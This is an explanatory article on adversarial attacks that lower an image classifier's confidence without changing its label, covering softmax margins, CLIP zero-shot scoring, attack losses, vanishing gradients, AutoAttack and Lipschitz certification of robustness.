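# Adversarial attacks that lower a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted class

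## Confidence, margin and predicted label

An image classifier gives each class a probability and predicts the class with the highest one. A deliberate change to the image, called an adversarial perturbation, can lower that probability without changing the predicted class. In *AirflowAttack* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026), a perturbation to an infrared picture of a beach lowered the probability of "beach" from 0.502 to 0.108, but the predicted label stayed the same. Researchers usually measure how often perturbations change the label, which largely leaves out changes in probability.

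### Logits, softmax and margin

The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A higher logit means a closer match between the image and the class. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, and need not add up to a fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

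Take a classifier with three classes (beach, harbor, island) and an image whose logits are 4, 2 and 1. The powers of e come to 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and their sum is 64.7. So:

- p(beach) = 54.6 / 64.7 = 0.844
- p(harbor) = 7.4 / 64.7 = 0.114
- p(island) = 2.7 / 64.7 = 0.042

Beach is the top-1 label, the class with the highest score. Its softmax probability, 0.844, is the classifier's confidence. The logit margin, or margin, is the highest logit minus the second-highest, here 4 − 2 = 2. The margin on an unattacked image is called the clean margin.

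Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 24 to all three makes them 28, 26 and 25 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The margin is still 2. It determines the ratio between the two largest probabilities (e² is about 7.4, and 0.844 is about 7.4 times 0.114), but not the confidence, which also depends on the logits for island and any other classes.

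### How CLIP scores an image

Much of the recent work on these attacks uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes how it was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Training moves the arrows of a matching image and text towards the same direction and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows, measures how well they agree. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

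This model can be used as a zero-shot classifier with no further training. The user writes a short text prompt for each class. Radford and colleagues found "A photo of a {label}." to be a good default, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the class name alone. The text encoder embeds these prompts once. For each new image, the image encoder produces one embedding, and the classifier takes its cosine similarity to every prompt embedding, multiplies the results by a constant called the logit scale, and applies softmax. The resulting confidences depend on the user's list of classes, so confidences from experiments with different lists are not directly comparable.

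The logit scale strongly affects confidence because cosines sit in a narrow range. *Modest-Align* (2025), a paper on training image-text models with little data, reports that scaled similarities in four image-text datasets cluster around 30, which at a scale of 100 means cosines near 0.3. Suppose the beach picture has cosines of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.25 to its three prompts. Softmax on the unscaled cosines would give beach a probability of 0.339, barely above an even three-way split. Multiplying by 100 first gives logits of 28, 26 and 25, which are the shifted logits from before, and beach returns to 0.844.

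OpenAI's CLIP models usually use a logit scale of 100. Radford and colleagues let training adjust the scale, starting from about 14 (1 divided by a temperature of 0.07), and capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) follows OpenAI's released code and defines the CLIP logit as 100 times the cosine. The scale also affects further training. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) compares scales of 14, 33, 50 and 100 and finds that the training loss converges best at 100.

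With a scale of 14.3 instead of 100, the same beach picture would get a confidence of 0.416. The label would still be beach, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Changing this one constant can therefore halve a CLIP model's confidence without an attack and without changing any label.

This is also a reason not to read a confidence of 0.8 as "right eight times in ten". A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy in this way. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is calculated by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, then averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. Levine and colleagues measured an average ECE of 4.69% for one ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and 6.68% for a ViT-L/14 version with the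 same training data. Dividing all the logits by one fitted number reduced these to 3.06% and 1.36% without changing any predicted labels.

### ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14

Those two names refer to image encoders, or backbones, that are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the sequence through a transformer, the kind of network that underlies language models. The letter in each name stands for the model's size (B for Base, L for Large), and the number is the side of a patch in pixels. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide yields HW/P² patches of side P, so smaller patches mean a longer sequence and more computation.

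| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Width of each layer | 768 | 1,024 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 16 |
| Parameters, approximately | 86 million | 307 million |
| Input image | 224 × 224 pixels | 224 × 224 pixels |
| Patches | 7 × 7 = 49 | 16 × 16 = 256 |
| Length of the CLIP embedding | 512 | 768 |

The layer counts, widths and embedding lengths come from Radford and colleagues, and the parameter counts are those Dosovitskiy and colleagues give for Base and Large. OpenAI also trained a ViT-L/14 on 336-pixel images, which divide into 576 patches. Radford and colleagues mean this model when they write "CLIP" without qualification. ViT-L/14 differs from ViT-B/32 in depth, width, patch size and embedding length, so if it behaves differently under attack, we can't determine which difference is responsible from this comparison alone.

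### Adversarial perturbations

The attacker adds a pattern of small changes to the pixels. A budget, written epsilon or ε, limits the pattern, most often by capping how much any single pixel can change on the scale from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). With a budget of 8/255, each pixel can move up or down by at most 8 steps. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) uses budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. Su and colleagues allow 100/255, but the average pixel in their main pattern moves by only about 3.4 steps, and the largest change is 87.6.

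How the attacker finds the pattern depends on access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model and can compute its gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. The attacker chooses a loss, a number to push down, to match the aim of the attack. It might be the probability of the correct class, or the agreement between the clean and attacked embeddings. The attacker then repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, shifts the pixels to lower it, and trims any pixel change that exceeds the budget. Silva and colleagues run 250 rounds of this. A label-preserving attack must also keep the top-1 label the same while changing the confidence.

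An attacker without access to the target model can compute the perturbation on another model, the surrogate, and apply it to the target, hoping it transfers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates white-box from black-box attacks in its taxonomy and covers transferability under its own heading. Transfer can fail badly. Silva and colleagues attacked a CLIP model directly and had a success rate of about 99% at keeping the correct caption out of first place on one photo collection. Perturbations computed on that model had a success rate of only about 6% against a CLIP model with a different type of backbone.

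A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern added to every image. It takes little compute to use because it is computed only once, but it isn't tailored to individual images. Su and colleagues compute a universal pattern on a ViT-B/32 surrogate and add it, unchanged, to the inputs of other models.

### Four ways to measure the damage

A flip is a change in the top-1 label between the clean and attacked versions of an image, and the flip rate is the share of images that flip. Measuring the flip rate doesn't require the correct labels, as measuring accuracy loss does, because it only compares the model's two predictions. Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 images correctly, and an attack makes 20 of those wrong, moves 10 others from one wrong class to another, and corrects 5. The flip rate is 35%, while accuracy falls by 15 percentage points. A third measure, the share of initially correct images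 that the attack makes wrong, is 20 out of 60, or 33%.

All of these can be called "attack success rate". Su and colleagues use the term for the flip rate. Silva and colleagues use it in their retrieval tests for the share of images whose correct caption drops out of the top results. For zero-shot classification they report the remaining accuracy instead, so a strong attack has a low number there but a high one in the retrieval results. Even two flip rates may not be comparable. Su and colleagues count flips among scene classes and, separately, among 1,000 candidate captions. The caption count is far higher because any change of nearest caption counts as a flip, even if the scene is the same.

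Then there is the fall in probability, and the fall in cosine similarity, which some authors also call a drop in confidence. Su and colleagues do so in their transfer results, where the figures for confidence drop are average falls in cosine similarity to the correct caption. The two quantities can part company completely. Here is the beach picture again, at a logit scale of 100, after three invented attacks:

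| | Cosines to beach, harbor, island | Fall in cosine to beach | Probability of beach | Top-1 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.280, 0.260, 0.250 | – | 0.844 | beach |
| All cosines fall together | 0.200, 0.180, 0.170 | 0.080 | 0.844 | beach |
| Cosines bunch up | 0.272, 0.271, 0.270 | 0.008 | 0.367 | beach |
| Harbor overtakes beach | 0.275, 0.277, 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.434 | harbor |

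Lowering all three cosines by the same amount causes by far the largest loss of similarity in the table, but the predicted label, accuracy and probability stay the same. The only attack that flips the label causes the smallest loss of similarity. The attack that moves the cosines closer together lowers the probability of beach more than the label-flipping attack does.

When an attack changes the predicted label, the classifier's confidence refers to a different class than before. In the last row, the probability of beach has dropped to 0.434, while the classifier's confidence, now in harbor, is 0.530. Confidence can even be higher than it was before the attack. Su and colleagues report a farmland image with a clean confidence of 0.090 that was classified as "tall buildings" at 0.186 under attack. Average confidence over a whole test set mixes such cases with images that kept their label,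 so it doesn't measure how the attack changed the probability of any one class.

Lower confidence matters even when the label stays the same, because people and programs use confidence thresholds to make decisions. For example, a sorting program may accept any label with a confidence of 0.8 or above and send the rest to a human reviewer. An attack that pushes enough correctly labeled images below 0.8 can stall the system by giving the reviewer too many images to check.

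## Why confidence can fall far without a flip

The label depends only on the top class's lead over the runner-up, while confidence depends on its lead over every other class. An attack that slightly narrows the lead over many classes can therefore cut confidence heavily without changing the label. The number of classes limits how far confidence can fall this way. Whether an attack lowers confidence this way or pushes toward a label change depends largely on the loss the attacker chooses.

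### The confidence that a margin allows

Dividing the numerator and denominator of softmax by the exponential of the top logit leaves a formula for confidence that contains only gaps, where a gap is the top logit minus a rival's logit:

confidence = 1 / (1 + sum over all rivals of exp(−gap))

In the three-class example with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the gaps from beach are 2 to harbor and 3 to island. The exponentials of the negated gaps are 0.135 and 0.050, so the classifier's confidence in beach is 1 / (1 + 0.135 + 0.050) = 0.844.

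The margin, m, is the smallest gap. The nearest rival adds exp(−m) to the sum, and no other rival can add more than that. With K classes there are K − 1 rivals, so the sum is largest, at (K − 1) × exp(−m), when all of them are equally close. It shrinks towards exp(−m) when all but one are far behind. The confidence therefore lies between two limits:

- lowest: 1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−m)), with all rivals level
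- highest: 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), with one close rival and the rest far behind

| Margin | Lowest, 10 classes | Lowest, 169 classes | Lowest, 1,000 classes | Highest, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.992 | 0.957 | 0.99995 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.469 | 0.129 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 0.691 | 0.107 | 0.020 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.042 | 0.007 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.500 |

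With 1,000 classes, a top class that leads by 3 logits may have a confidence of 0.95 or of 0.02.

With K classes, the predicted class can have a confidence just above 1/K, because the probabilities add up to 1 and can all be nearly equal. A class with a probability above 0.5 is always the predicted class, because the other classes' probabilities add up to less than 0.5. An attack that flips the label must therefore leave the original class at 0.5 or less. If the original class's probability is between 1/K and 0.5, the label may or may not have changed.

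A large drop in confidence without a flip also requires many classes. If the top class has a confidence of 0.108, no other class can have more than that, so at least nine others must share the remaining 0.892. Confidence can't drop below 0.5 without a flip in a two-class model, or below one third in a three-class model.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, use 1/K as the lowest target confidence in attacks that change confidence but keep the label. One attack draws a random target confidence between 1/K and 1 for each image. Another lowers confidence towards 1/K on correctly labeled images and raises it towards 1 on wrongly labeled ones, to make the calibration error as large as possible. If the model labels a share q of the images correctly, those images contribute at most q × (1 − 1/K) to the error and the others at most 1 − q, so the total is at most 1 − q/K. For a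 model with 169 classes and 60% accuracy, this limit is 0.996 out of 1.

### One confidence, many margins

The attack on the infrared beach picture lowered the classifier's confidence from 0.502 to 0.108. For a classifier with 169 classes, a confidence of 0.502 means that the exponentials in the formula add up to 0.992. If the 168 rival classes have equal scores, each adds 0.0059 to the sum and trails the predicted class by 5.13. If one rival accounts for nearly all of the sum, it trails by only 0.008. The same confidence before the attack is therefore consistent with either a large margin or one so thin that almost any change to the picture could close it.

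At a confidence of 0.108, the rival classes' exponentials add up to 8.26. If the rivals all have equal logits, each contributes 0.049 and its logit is 3.01 below the predicted class's. Confidence has then fallen by nearly four fifths, but almost three fifths of the margin remains. If the rivals' logits are uneven, the margin could be anything from 3.01 down to zero, so the two probabilities alone don't show how close the label came to changing.

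The spread of the rivals also affects how early confidence starts to fall. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) moved in a straight line from clean images to their adversarial versions and found that the target class's logit changed almost in proportion to the distance, with a correlation above 0.9. Suppose the margin shrinks just as steadily from 10 to 0. With one close rival, confidence barely falls until shortly before the flip. It is still 0.993 at the halfway point and 0.731 when nine tenths of the margin are gone. With 168 equally strong rivals, it is 0.469 at the halfway point and 0.016 at nine tenths.

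### Changes that all logits share

The confidence formula contains only the gaps between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the confidence nor the label. We can therefore subtract the average change from each logit's change without altering the attack's effect on either. Suppose an attack changes the beach, harbor and island logits by −6, −5 and −4. Subtracting the average of −5 leaves −1, 0 and +1. Beach's logit falls by 6 but its margin falls by only 1, and its confidence drops from 0.844 to 0.576.

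In a CLIP classifier, an attack that lowers an image's similarity to the correct caption can also greatly lower its similarity to other captions, because the captions' own embeddings may be similar. Suppose the captions for beach and harbor have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If an attack moves the image embedding a short distance directly away from the beach caption, its cosine to harbor falls about 0.8 times as much as its cosine to beach. (Keeping the embedding at unit length changes this only slightly.) At a logit scale of 100, a fall of 0.08 in the cosine to beach lowers the beach logit by 8 but reduces its margin over harbor by only about 1.6.

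The drops in similarity that Su and colleagues report therefore give the change in only one logit. Working out the margin also requires the changes in the other classes' logits.

### Three losses and their gradients

An attacker can change the logits only by changing pixels, and a change to one pixel moves all the logits. The gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels is a weighted sum of the logits' pixel gradients, where each logit's weight is the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit. These weights depend on the loss, and they show which logits an attack pushes and how hard.

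Attackers commonly use one of three losses. They can lower the probability of the top class, p₁. They can raise the cross-entropy, −log p₁, which is the usual training loss for classifiers. Or they can raise the margin loss, the highest rival logit minus the top logit, in the form that Carlini and Wagner made standard. This loss is the negative of the margin, so it turns positive when the predicted class flips. The table shows the pushes in general and for the beach picture, whose logits are 4, 2 and 1.

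| The attacker | Push on the top logit | Push on rival j | Beach | Harbor | Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowers the probability p₁ | −p₁(1 − p₁) | +p₁pⱼ | −0.132 | +0.096 | +0.035 |
| raises the cross-entropy | −(1 − p₁) | +pⱼ | −0.156 | +0.114 | +0.042 |
| raises the margin loss | −1 | +1 for the nearest, 0 for the rest | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The pushes in each row sum to zero, apart from rounding, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any of these losses.

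*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gradient for lowering the probability p₁ is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p₁. The two gradients therefore have the same direction and differ only in size. That difference has no effect in projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, when the budget caps the change to each pixel, because PGD then moves every pixel up or down by a fixed step according to the sign of its gradient.

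Cross-entropy divides the upward push among the rivals in proportion to their probabilities, so harbor gets 73% of it and island 27%. According to Xie and colleagues, this gives the attack several directions to explore but makes it hard to concentrate on one. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the gradient in a way that shows this drawback. For the beach picture, the gradient is 0.156 times the gradient of (harbor − beach) plus 0.042 times the gradient of (island − harbor). Only the first term works directly towards a flip. The second uses some of the push to raise island relative to harbor. With 168 level rivals there are 167 such extra terms, and the largest, at 0.495 and 0.492, weigh almost as much as the margin term, at 0.498.

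The 169-class example shows how much this matters. Start from the margin of 5.13 with level rivals, and compare two logit changes of the same length, 3.63. (Length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.)

| | Following the margin loss | Following cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the top logit | −2.57 | −3.62 |
| Change in the rivals' logits | +2.57 for one, 0 for the other 167 | +0.02 for each |
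| Margin afterwards | 0 | 1.49 |
| Confidence afterwards | 0.067 | 0.026 |

Cross-entropy lowers the confidence more than the margin loss does, but it leaves the predicted class ahead by 1.49 logits, while the margin loss brings the top two classes to a tie. Kalita and Singh (2026) prove in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that a flip needs a logit change of at least the margin divided by the square root of two, so no shorter change could produce that tie. Cross-entropy would need a change of length 5.12 to reach a tie, about 41% longer.

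If the confidence is 0.502 because of one close rival instead, the difference disappears. Cross-entropy then pushes the top logit down by 0.498 and the rival's logit up by almost the same amount, which is the direction of the margin loss. A logit change of length 0.006 is enough to make the two classes tie.

Most images will fall somewhere between these extremes. A cross-entropy attack also tends to concentrate on fewer rival classes as it proceeds, because a rival whose probability rises gets a larger share of the next update. The comparison assumes that the logits can be adjusted freely. In a real network, some combinations of logit changes need far larger pixel changes than others, so logit changes of equal length may need different perturbation budgets.

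### The margin measured in probabilities

Xie and colleagues propose a compromise between cross-entropy and the margin loss. Their probability margin loss is the highest rival probability minus the probability of the correct class. For the beach picture, harbor gets 87% of the upward push and island gets 13%. As the probabilities of beach and harbor approach each other, island's share falls towards zero.

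Obadinma and colleagues use the same quantity to lower confidence without changing the label. Their underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the probability of the predicted class and that of its nearest rival, but accepts a step only if the label stays the same. An attacker can therefore use the same loss to flip labels or to keep them, depending on which steps they accept.

An attack can close this gap without reaching the lowest possible confidence. If it raises harbor's logit from 2 to 4 and leaves island's at 1, the gap is zero but the confidence is 0.488, well above the floor of one third.

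Results conflict on how well the probability margin works for flipping labels. Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses in attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. In one version of the test, with randomly chosen target classes, the logit margin succeeded on every image and the probability margin on 44%. When they counted only the hardest target for each image, the probability margin succeeded on 18%. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but with random targets its changes were about 25% larger on average than those of the logit margin. Xie and colleagues, however, report that the probability margin beats other single attacks on the top-ranked robust models for three image datasets.

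A likely explanation is that the attacks use the gradient differently. Carlini and Wagner's method weighs the loss against the size of the image change, so the size term dominates when the loss gradient is tiny. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ for cross-entropy near the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so no single weighting works for the whole search. Xie and colleagues' attack uses only the gradient's signs, so small gradients don't weaken it unless the computer rounds them to zero.

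### Gradients that vanish at high confidence

The cross-entropy gradient on each logit shrinks as p₁ approaches 1, and it does sometimes round to zero. Yu and colleagues take 2⁻¹⁰, 2⁻²³ and 2⁻⁵² as the largest errors in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. With one close rival class, 1 − p₁ is roughly exp(−m), where m is the logit margin, so it falls below these values at margins of about 6.9, 15.9 and 36. A CLIP classifier with a logit scale of 100 reaches a margin of 6.9 when the cosine similarities of its two best captions differ by only 0.069.

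These thresholds are rough, because computers store very small numbers more precisely than numbers near 1. The rivals' probabilities can therefore stay above zero after 1 − p₁ has rounded to zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the exponent range of 32-bit numbers as roughly −127 to 127, which puts the limit for a rival at a gap of about 88. Once the pushes from the top class and its rivals are all zero, the attack has no direction to follow and returns an image with its label unchanged, even if a flip was within reach.

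Multiplying a model's logits by a large constant can cause this failure. It makes the attack less effective, but the model is exactly as easy to fool as before because every predicted label stays the same.

Carlini and Wagner found that this effect explained why defensive distillation had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defense trains a network with softmax inputs divided by a constant such as 100, then removes the division when the network is in use. The network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. In their test, the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Their attacks, which use the margin loss on the logits, succeeded on every image.

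A companion paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), repaired an older attack by dividing the softmax inputs to make them smaller and making two other minor changes. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of digit images while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The single-step fast gradient sign method still failed after the same division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

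Croce and Hein tested this directly on a model that Atzmon and colleagues had trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran the same 100 rounds of PGD on the cross-entropy each time. Without division, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits made the attack far stronger, with no other change to it.

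In the full evaluation, this model labeled 81.30% of clean images correctly. AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that Croce and Hein propose, cut its accuracy to 40.22%. Seven variants of the cross-entropy attack all left it at 78.94%, so they missed most of the correct labels that an attack could change. Yu and colleagues attacked the model again, using the same number of rounds for each loss, and its accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the margin loss.

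### Choosing the scale

The scale of the logits also affects how an attack divides its push among the rivals. If we multiply the beach picture's logits by 10, harbor gets 99.995% of the upward push under cross-entropy, but the total push, 1 − p₁, falls to about two billionths. If we divide them by 10, the total grows to 0.61, but harbor's share drops to 52%. The best scale depends on the model, because larger logits concentrate the push on the nearest rival but also shrink it.

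Some evaluations enlarge logits and others shrink them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) tests a defense that gives some training images more weight than others. Its attack multiplies the logits by 10 before softmax, which strengthens the gradient enough to bypass the defense. The attacker needs the scaling only while searching for the perturbation.

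Yu and colleagues choose the scale before each step to maximize the scale times (1 − p₁). The optimal rescaled margin is 1.28 for a single rival and about 4.0 for 168 tied rivals. An earlier version of their method always rescaled the margin to 1. Adapting the scale makes little practical difference. On the Atzmon model, the fixed version reduced accuracy to 40.15% and the adaptive one to 40.12%, compared with 79.12% for cross-entropy without rescaling.

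### The DLR loss

Croce and Hein remove the problem of scale by dividing the margin by another gap. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, for a correctly classified image, is

DLR = −(top logit − second logit) / (top logit − third logit)

For the beach picture, DLR is −2/3, or about −0.67. Adding 24 to every logit doesn't change either gap, and multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both gaps by 100, so neither operation changes DLR. DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive once another class has a higher logit than the correct class.

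An attack step can raise the cross-entropy while lowering DLR. Suppose an attack raises island's logit from 1 to 2, level with harbor. Beach's confidence falls from 0.844 to 0.787, so the cross-entropy rises, as the attacker intends. But the margin over harbor is still 2, and DLR drops to −1, its lowest possible value, so an attack that maximizes DLR would avoid this step.

Under Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD, 43 models trained to resist attacks had an average accuracy of 54.00% when the attack used cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. In one of a few extreme cases, a network by Pang and colleagues had 85.58% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% under AutoAttack.

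AutoAttack combines four attacks because each loss fails in different cases. The first is PGD with cross-entropy, and the second is PGD with a version of the DLR loss that targets nine different wrong classes in turn. The third searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth is a black-box attack that doesn't use gradients, so vanishing gradients can't affect it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, 13 had accuracy over ten percentage points lower than their designers had reported.

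DLR isn't always the best loss to use alone. On the Atzmon model, Yu and colleagues measured 45.10% accuracy under attack with DLR, five points higher than with the margin loss. On several other models, cross-entropy was slightly stronger than both. For one network trained to enlarge its margins, attacks with the three losses left between 47.69% and 48.69% accuracy, while the far longer AutoAttack run left 39.76%.

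### Imbalanced gradients

An attack can also fail when its gradients are neither zero nor tiny. The margin loss has one part that raises the rival's logit and another that lowers the top logit, and their gradients can push the same pixel in opposite directions. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for cases where one part's gradient outweighs the other's and steers the attack in a poor direction.

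Their illustration has a single input number, which starts at 0 and which the attacker can move anywhere between −2 and +2. Moving it up lowers the correct class's logit steeply, while moving it down raises the rival's logit more gently. The steeper slope dominates the combined gradient, so the attack moves the input to +2, where the label stays the same, even though moving it to −2 would have flipped the label.

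The same thing happens in trained networks. Ma and colleagues found four defended models on which attacking only the rival's logit worked better than attacking the full margin. On these models, the cross-entropy attack performed almost the same as an attack that only lowered the correct class's logit. That fits the 169-class example, where the cross-entropy attack acts almost entirely on the top class. For one image, the attack could have succeeded by raising the correct class's logit, which is the opposite of what an attack on confidence tries to do.

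The proposed remedy, margin decomposition, uses only one part of the margin loss for the first 20 of 100 steps, then the whole loss for the other 80. The part used first alternates from one restart to the next. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three defenses with strong imbalance and for standard adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images.

| Defense | Clean | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
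|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 73.05 | 73.12 | 45.07 | 36.46 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 69.35 | 69.56 | 42.16 | 36.65 |
| Bilateral training | 90.73 | 61.20 | 61.50 | 39.39 | 36.61 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.25 | 45.32 | 51.49 | 44.70 | 44.45 |

The first three defenses look much more robust than standard adversarial training when attacked using cross-entropy or the margin loss, but less robust when attacked using AutoAttack. The margin loss fails here as badly as cross-entropy, so switching from confidence to margin doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

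All three defenses use label smoothing, which trains a model to give some probability to the wrong classes and to spread it evenly among them. To test whether this causes the imbalance, Ma and colleagues trained an ordinary network with and without smoothing. Without it, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.00%. With it, accuracy was 10.86% under PGD but still 0.00% under margin decomposition. Smoothing therefore only made the network look more robust. It also encourages the wrong classes to have equal probabilities, which lets confidence fall furthest without changing the predicted class.

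Ma and colleagues measure imbalance with a ratio. They take the pixels where the two parts of the loss disagree and sum the gradient separately over those where raising the rival class dominates and those where lowering the top class dominates. The ratio is the larger sum divided by the smaller. A high ratio is a reason to doubt the attack, but it doesn't rank the models. The defense MART had a higher ratio than two other defenses, yet its accuracy under the margin decomposition attack was 12 and 34 percentage points higher than theirs.

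A low flip rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness if it comes from one attack with one loss. An evaluator can check the gradient for zeros, rescale the logits, target several other classes in turn and add an attack that uses no gradients. If the original attack lowered confidence or similarity, the evaluator should also run one designed to flip labels, on the same images and with the same budget. If many labels then change, the original attack left them unchanged because of its loss.

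## When a margin guarantees that the label holds

Attacks can show that a label is easy to change, but they can't prove that it is safe, because a better attack may exist. A proof has to cover every perturbation up to some size. Most such proofs combine the clean margin with a limit on how far a perturbation of that size can move the logits.

### The flip inequality

Under Kalita and Singh's inequality, which gave the shortest flipping change in the 169-class example, a flip requires

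clean margin ≤ √2 × length of the logit change

The proof takes four steps:

1. Let a be the change in the top class's logit, and b the change in the logit of the rival that overtakes it. The top class led this rival by at least the margin m, so the rival must gain at least m on it: b − a ≥ m.
2. The difference between two numbers is never larger than their sizes added together, so m ≤ |a| + |b|.
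3. For any two numbers, |a| + |b| ≤ √2 × √(a² + b²). Squaring both sides and rearranging turns this into (|a| − |b|)² ≥ 0, which is always true.
4. √(a² + b²) is at most the length of the whole logit change, which also includes the changes in all the other logits.

No constant smaller than √2 would work. The beach picture has logits of 4, 2 and 1, so its margin is 2. Lowering beach by 1 and raising harbor by 1 produces a tie at 3. This change has a length of √2, and √2 × √2 equals the margin. A cruder proof bounds the change in each of the two logits separately by the whole length, which gives a constant of 2. For this picture, it would guarantee the label only against logit changes shorter than 1, instead of about 1.41.

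The inequality doesn't work in reverse, because a long logit change can leave the predicted class unchanged if all the logits fall together. Subtracting the average change from each logit's change removes this shared shift, and the inequality still holds. For the earlier changes of −6, −5 and −4, this reduces the length from 8.8 to 1.4.

A margin therefore protects a label only if the attack can't move the logits far enough to close it. Suppose again that a zero-shot CLIP classifier's captions for beach and harbor have a cosine similarity of 0.8, which puts their embeddings √(2 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.63 apart. At a logit scale of 100, moving the image embedding by a distance d changes the gap between the beach and harbor logits by at most 63 × d. To close a margin of 2, an attack must move the embedding by at least 0.032, or turn it by about 1.8 degrees. The pixel change needed to do this depends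 on the image encoder, so it can't be determined from the margin alone.

### Lipschitz certificates

If a network's logits have Lipschitz constant L, changing an image by a distance d moves them by at most L × d. Here d is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that no perturbation shorter than m / (√2 × L) can change the predicted label, where m is the margin between the highest logit and the second highest.

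This length is a different measure from a per-pixel budget. A 32 × 32 color image has 3,072 pixel values, so a budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with a length of up to 1.74. For a 224 × 224 color image, the same budget allows a length of up to 12.2.

A model with a larger margin can flip first if its logits move faster. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) reports estimated Lipschitz constants of 13.70 for an undefended network on CIFAR-10 and 1.32 for one trained to keep its constant small. Suppose two classifiers have these constants, together with invented margins of 10 and 3:

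| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean margin | 10 | 3 |
| Clean confidence, with two classes | 0.99995 | 0.953 |
| Lipschitz constant | 13.70 | 1.32 |
| Largest loss of margin per unit of image change | 19.4 | 1.87 |
| Shortest perturbation that could flip the label | 0.52 | 1.61 |

Suppose also that the attacker finds the worst direction in each model, in which the top logit falls as fast as the rival class's logit rises. A perturbation of length 1 then changes Model A's predicted class but leaves Model B with a margin of 1.13. Model A started with higher confidence and more than three times the margin, but its logits change ten times as fast.

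The constants in this example are estimates from test images, but a guarantee needs an upper limit that holds for every possible image. Tsuzuku and colleagues calculate one by finding a limit for each layer and multiplying these limits together. The calculation is fast, but the result is loose. On an ordinary small network for 28 × 28 images, the median guaranteed length was 0.012. DeepFool, an attack that looks for small changes that flip the label, needed a median length of 0.97, about 80 times as much. Most of this gap came from the layer-by-layer calculation, which overestimated the network's true constant by a factor of about 40.

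Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore add √2 × c × L to every wrong class's logit during training, so the network gets a low loss only if the correct class leads by enough to guarantee the label against perturbations up to length c. This raised the median guaranteed length on the small network to 1.02, slightly more than DeepFool had needed against the ordinarily trained one. On a 16-layer network for photos of house numbers, the method guaranteed a length of only about 0.029 for the median image. Accuracy under an attack of length 0.5 rose from 21% to 55%, while accuracy on clean images fell by two percentage points. Both networks resisted much larger perturbations than the certificate could guarantee.

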